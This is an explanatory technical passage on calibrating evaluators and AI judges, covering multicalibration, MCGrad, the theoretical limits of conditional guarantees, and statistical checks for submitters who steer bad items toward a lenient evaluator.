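Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, many evaluators give a probability that an item is good. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often items are good, so that 80% of the items given 0.8 are good, for example. An evaluator can be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated within a group. Suppose 1,000 items get 0.8 and 800 of them are good. If 50 of the 1,000 are medical questions in Spanish, and only 20 of those are good, the evaluator is overconfident by 40 percentage points on that group.

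Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be approximately right in every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so a Spanish medical question counts towards "Spanish", "medical" and "Spanish and medical". For each group and each level of predicted probability,

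|average outcome − average prediction| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The algorithm looks for a group and level that break this limit, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. In the example, it would change 0.8 to 0.4 for the 50 Spanish medical questions, which reduces the overall squared error by 0.05 × 0.4², or 0.008. A correction for one group can upset another, but every correction lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

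The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the groups get smaller. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies the number of labels by 64. They improve on this bound, but rare groups still need the most labels.

Engineers often struggle to list the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country, and uses decision trees to find the combinations where predictions are wrong. Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. In live tests, it did significantly better than a standard correction on 24 of 27 models.

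*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies MCGrad to an AI judge that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from their own model family. Even when groups based on these features were not specified, the method reduced the worst group error by a median of 60% for length, 64% for position and 46% for model family. Specifying the groups reduced the error for length by about another third. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, probably in part because the method uses a numerical summary of the two answers and so acts as a second judge trained on human choices.

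In a mixture of evaluators, the groups should include the items each evaluator judges within each topic. Multicalibration can't give an evaluator knowledge it lacks. If an evaluator can only guess at medical answers, the correction will mostly move its probabilities toward the share of medical answers that are good. That still helps, because an operator can send uncertain items to a better evaluator, but wouldn't know to send on a confident guess. The correction doesn't protect groups that are missing from the labelled data, and it carries over any bias in the human labels.

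### Why no guarantee covers every input

Guaranteeing reliability for every single input would be better still, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why this is impossible without assumptions about the data. They consider methods that predict a range for some number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Existing methods can guarantee that 95% of ranges will contain the true value on average over all patients, whatever the data look like. But those ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

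Earlier work had shown that a guarantee for each individual patient fails. If no two patients are exactly alike, the data can't rule out that the next patient is an exception. Only ranges with an infinite average width could meet such a guarantee. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the equivalent would be to keep answering that the item could be good or bad.

Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% reliability in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method that is right 99.5% of the time overall automatically meets this requirement, because even if all its errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members (0.5 / 10). They prove that no method can do essentially better. Extending the requirement to every group of at least 1% would take 99.95% overall reliability, which usually makes the ranges too wide to be useful.

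The guarantee is achievable if someone names a limited set of groups in advance or restricts the groups to similar patients. An operator therefore has to either decide which groups matter or assume that an evaluator treats similar inputs similarly. People who steer inputs exploit that assumption by looking for small changes that lead to a different verdict.

### Signs of steering in live traffic

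Audits are occasional, but an operator can continuously monitor the share of items that each evaluator receives and the share of all items that the system accepts. If a lenient evaluator's share and the overall acceptance rate rise together, steering is one possible cause.

This example has 1,000 items, half of them bad. A strict evaluator receives 950 and accepts 98% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. A lenient evaluator receives 50 and accepts all the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The table compares what happens if people steer 100 bad items to the lenient evaluator with what happens if an outage sends it 100 ordinary items, half of them bad.

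| | Before | Steering | Outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items sent to the lenient evaluator | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Accepted by the lenient evaluator | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Accepted by the strict evaluator | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Accepted overall | 52% | 60% | 56% |
| Bad items accepted | 6% | 22% | 14% |

Steering lowers the lenient evaluator's acceptance rate because that evaluator now receives mostly bad items. An operator who watched each evaluator separately might conclude that the lenient one had become stricter. Its rate could rise instead if people have found a kind of bad item that it nearly always accepts. Nobody can see the last row, which is the one that matters, without an audit.

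The two numbers can also rise together for innocent reasons. A news event may bring in many good items on the lenient evaluator's topic. People who submit items may have learned what the rules require, or a policy in training may really have improved. The operator's staff may have changed the assignment rule, or a supplier may have updated an AI judge and made it stricter or more lenient.

A calculation rules out some of these possibilities. With the old acceptance rates and the new shares, the table's overall rate should be 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 90%, or 56%. The actual rate under the outage is also 56%, so the change in shares fully explains it. Under steering the actual rate is 60%, so either the items or the evaluators must have changed as well.

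According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this kind of reweighting is valid for a judge's errors if items of each kind are as likely to be correct as before and the old data include every kind that now arrives. They caution that a reweighted estimate can also be wrong because the weights are badly estimated or there is too little data. They also prove that unlabelled traffic can never guarantee that a judge's probabilities are still right, because the same inputs and scores are compatible with different correct answers.

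The operator therefore needs some new labels, though perhaps not many. Afrin and Shihab tested ways of correcting judges' probabilities on unfamiliar tasks. A correction fitted to 16 labelled items from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a standard correction fitted to a different task.

To look for steering, the operator should give a random sample of recently accepted items to the strict evaluator or an expert. If the items have really improved, most will pass again. In the steering example, only about 21% of the items that the lenient evaluator accepted would pass the strict one, down from about 55%. The operator can also give the lenient evaluator some of its old items again to see whether its severity has changed, and check a log of changes to the assignment rule to see whether staff caused the shift.

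Resubmissions are the most direct evidence that people are seeking out the lenient evaluator. If many items reach it soon after a strict evaluator rejected nearly identical versions, and the edits change which evaluator is assigned but not the substance, a news event or an outage is an unlikely explanation. Some people may only be correcting an honest mistake, such as the wrong subject category, so the operator should check whether the new category fits before accusing anyone.
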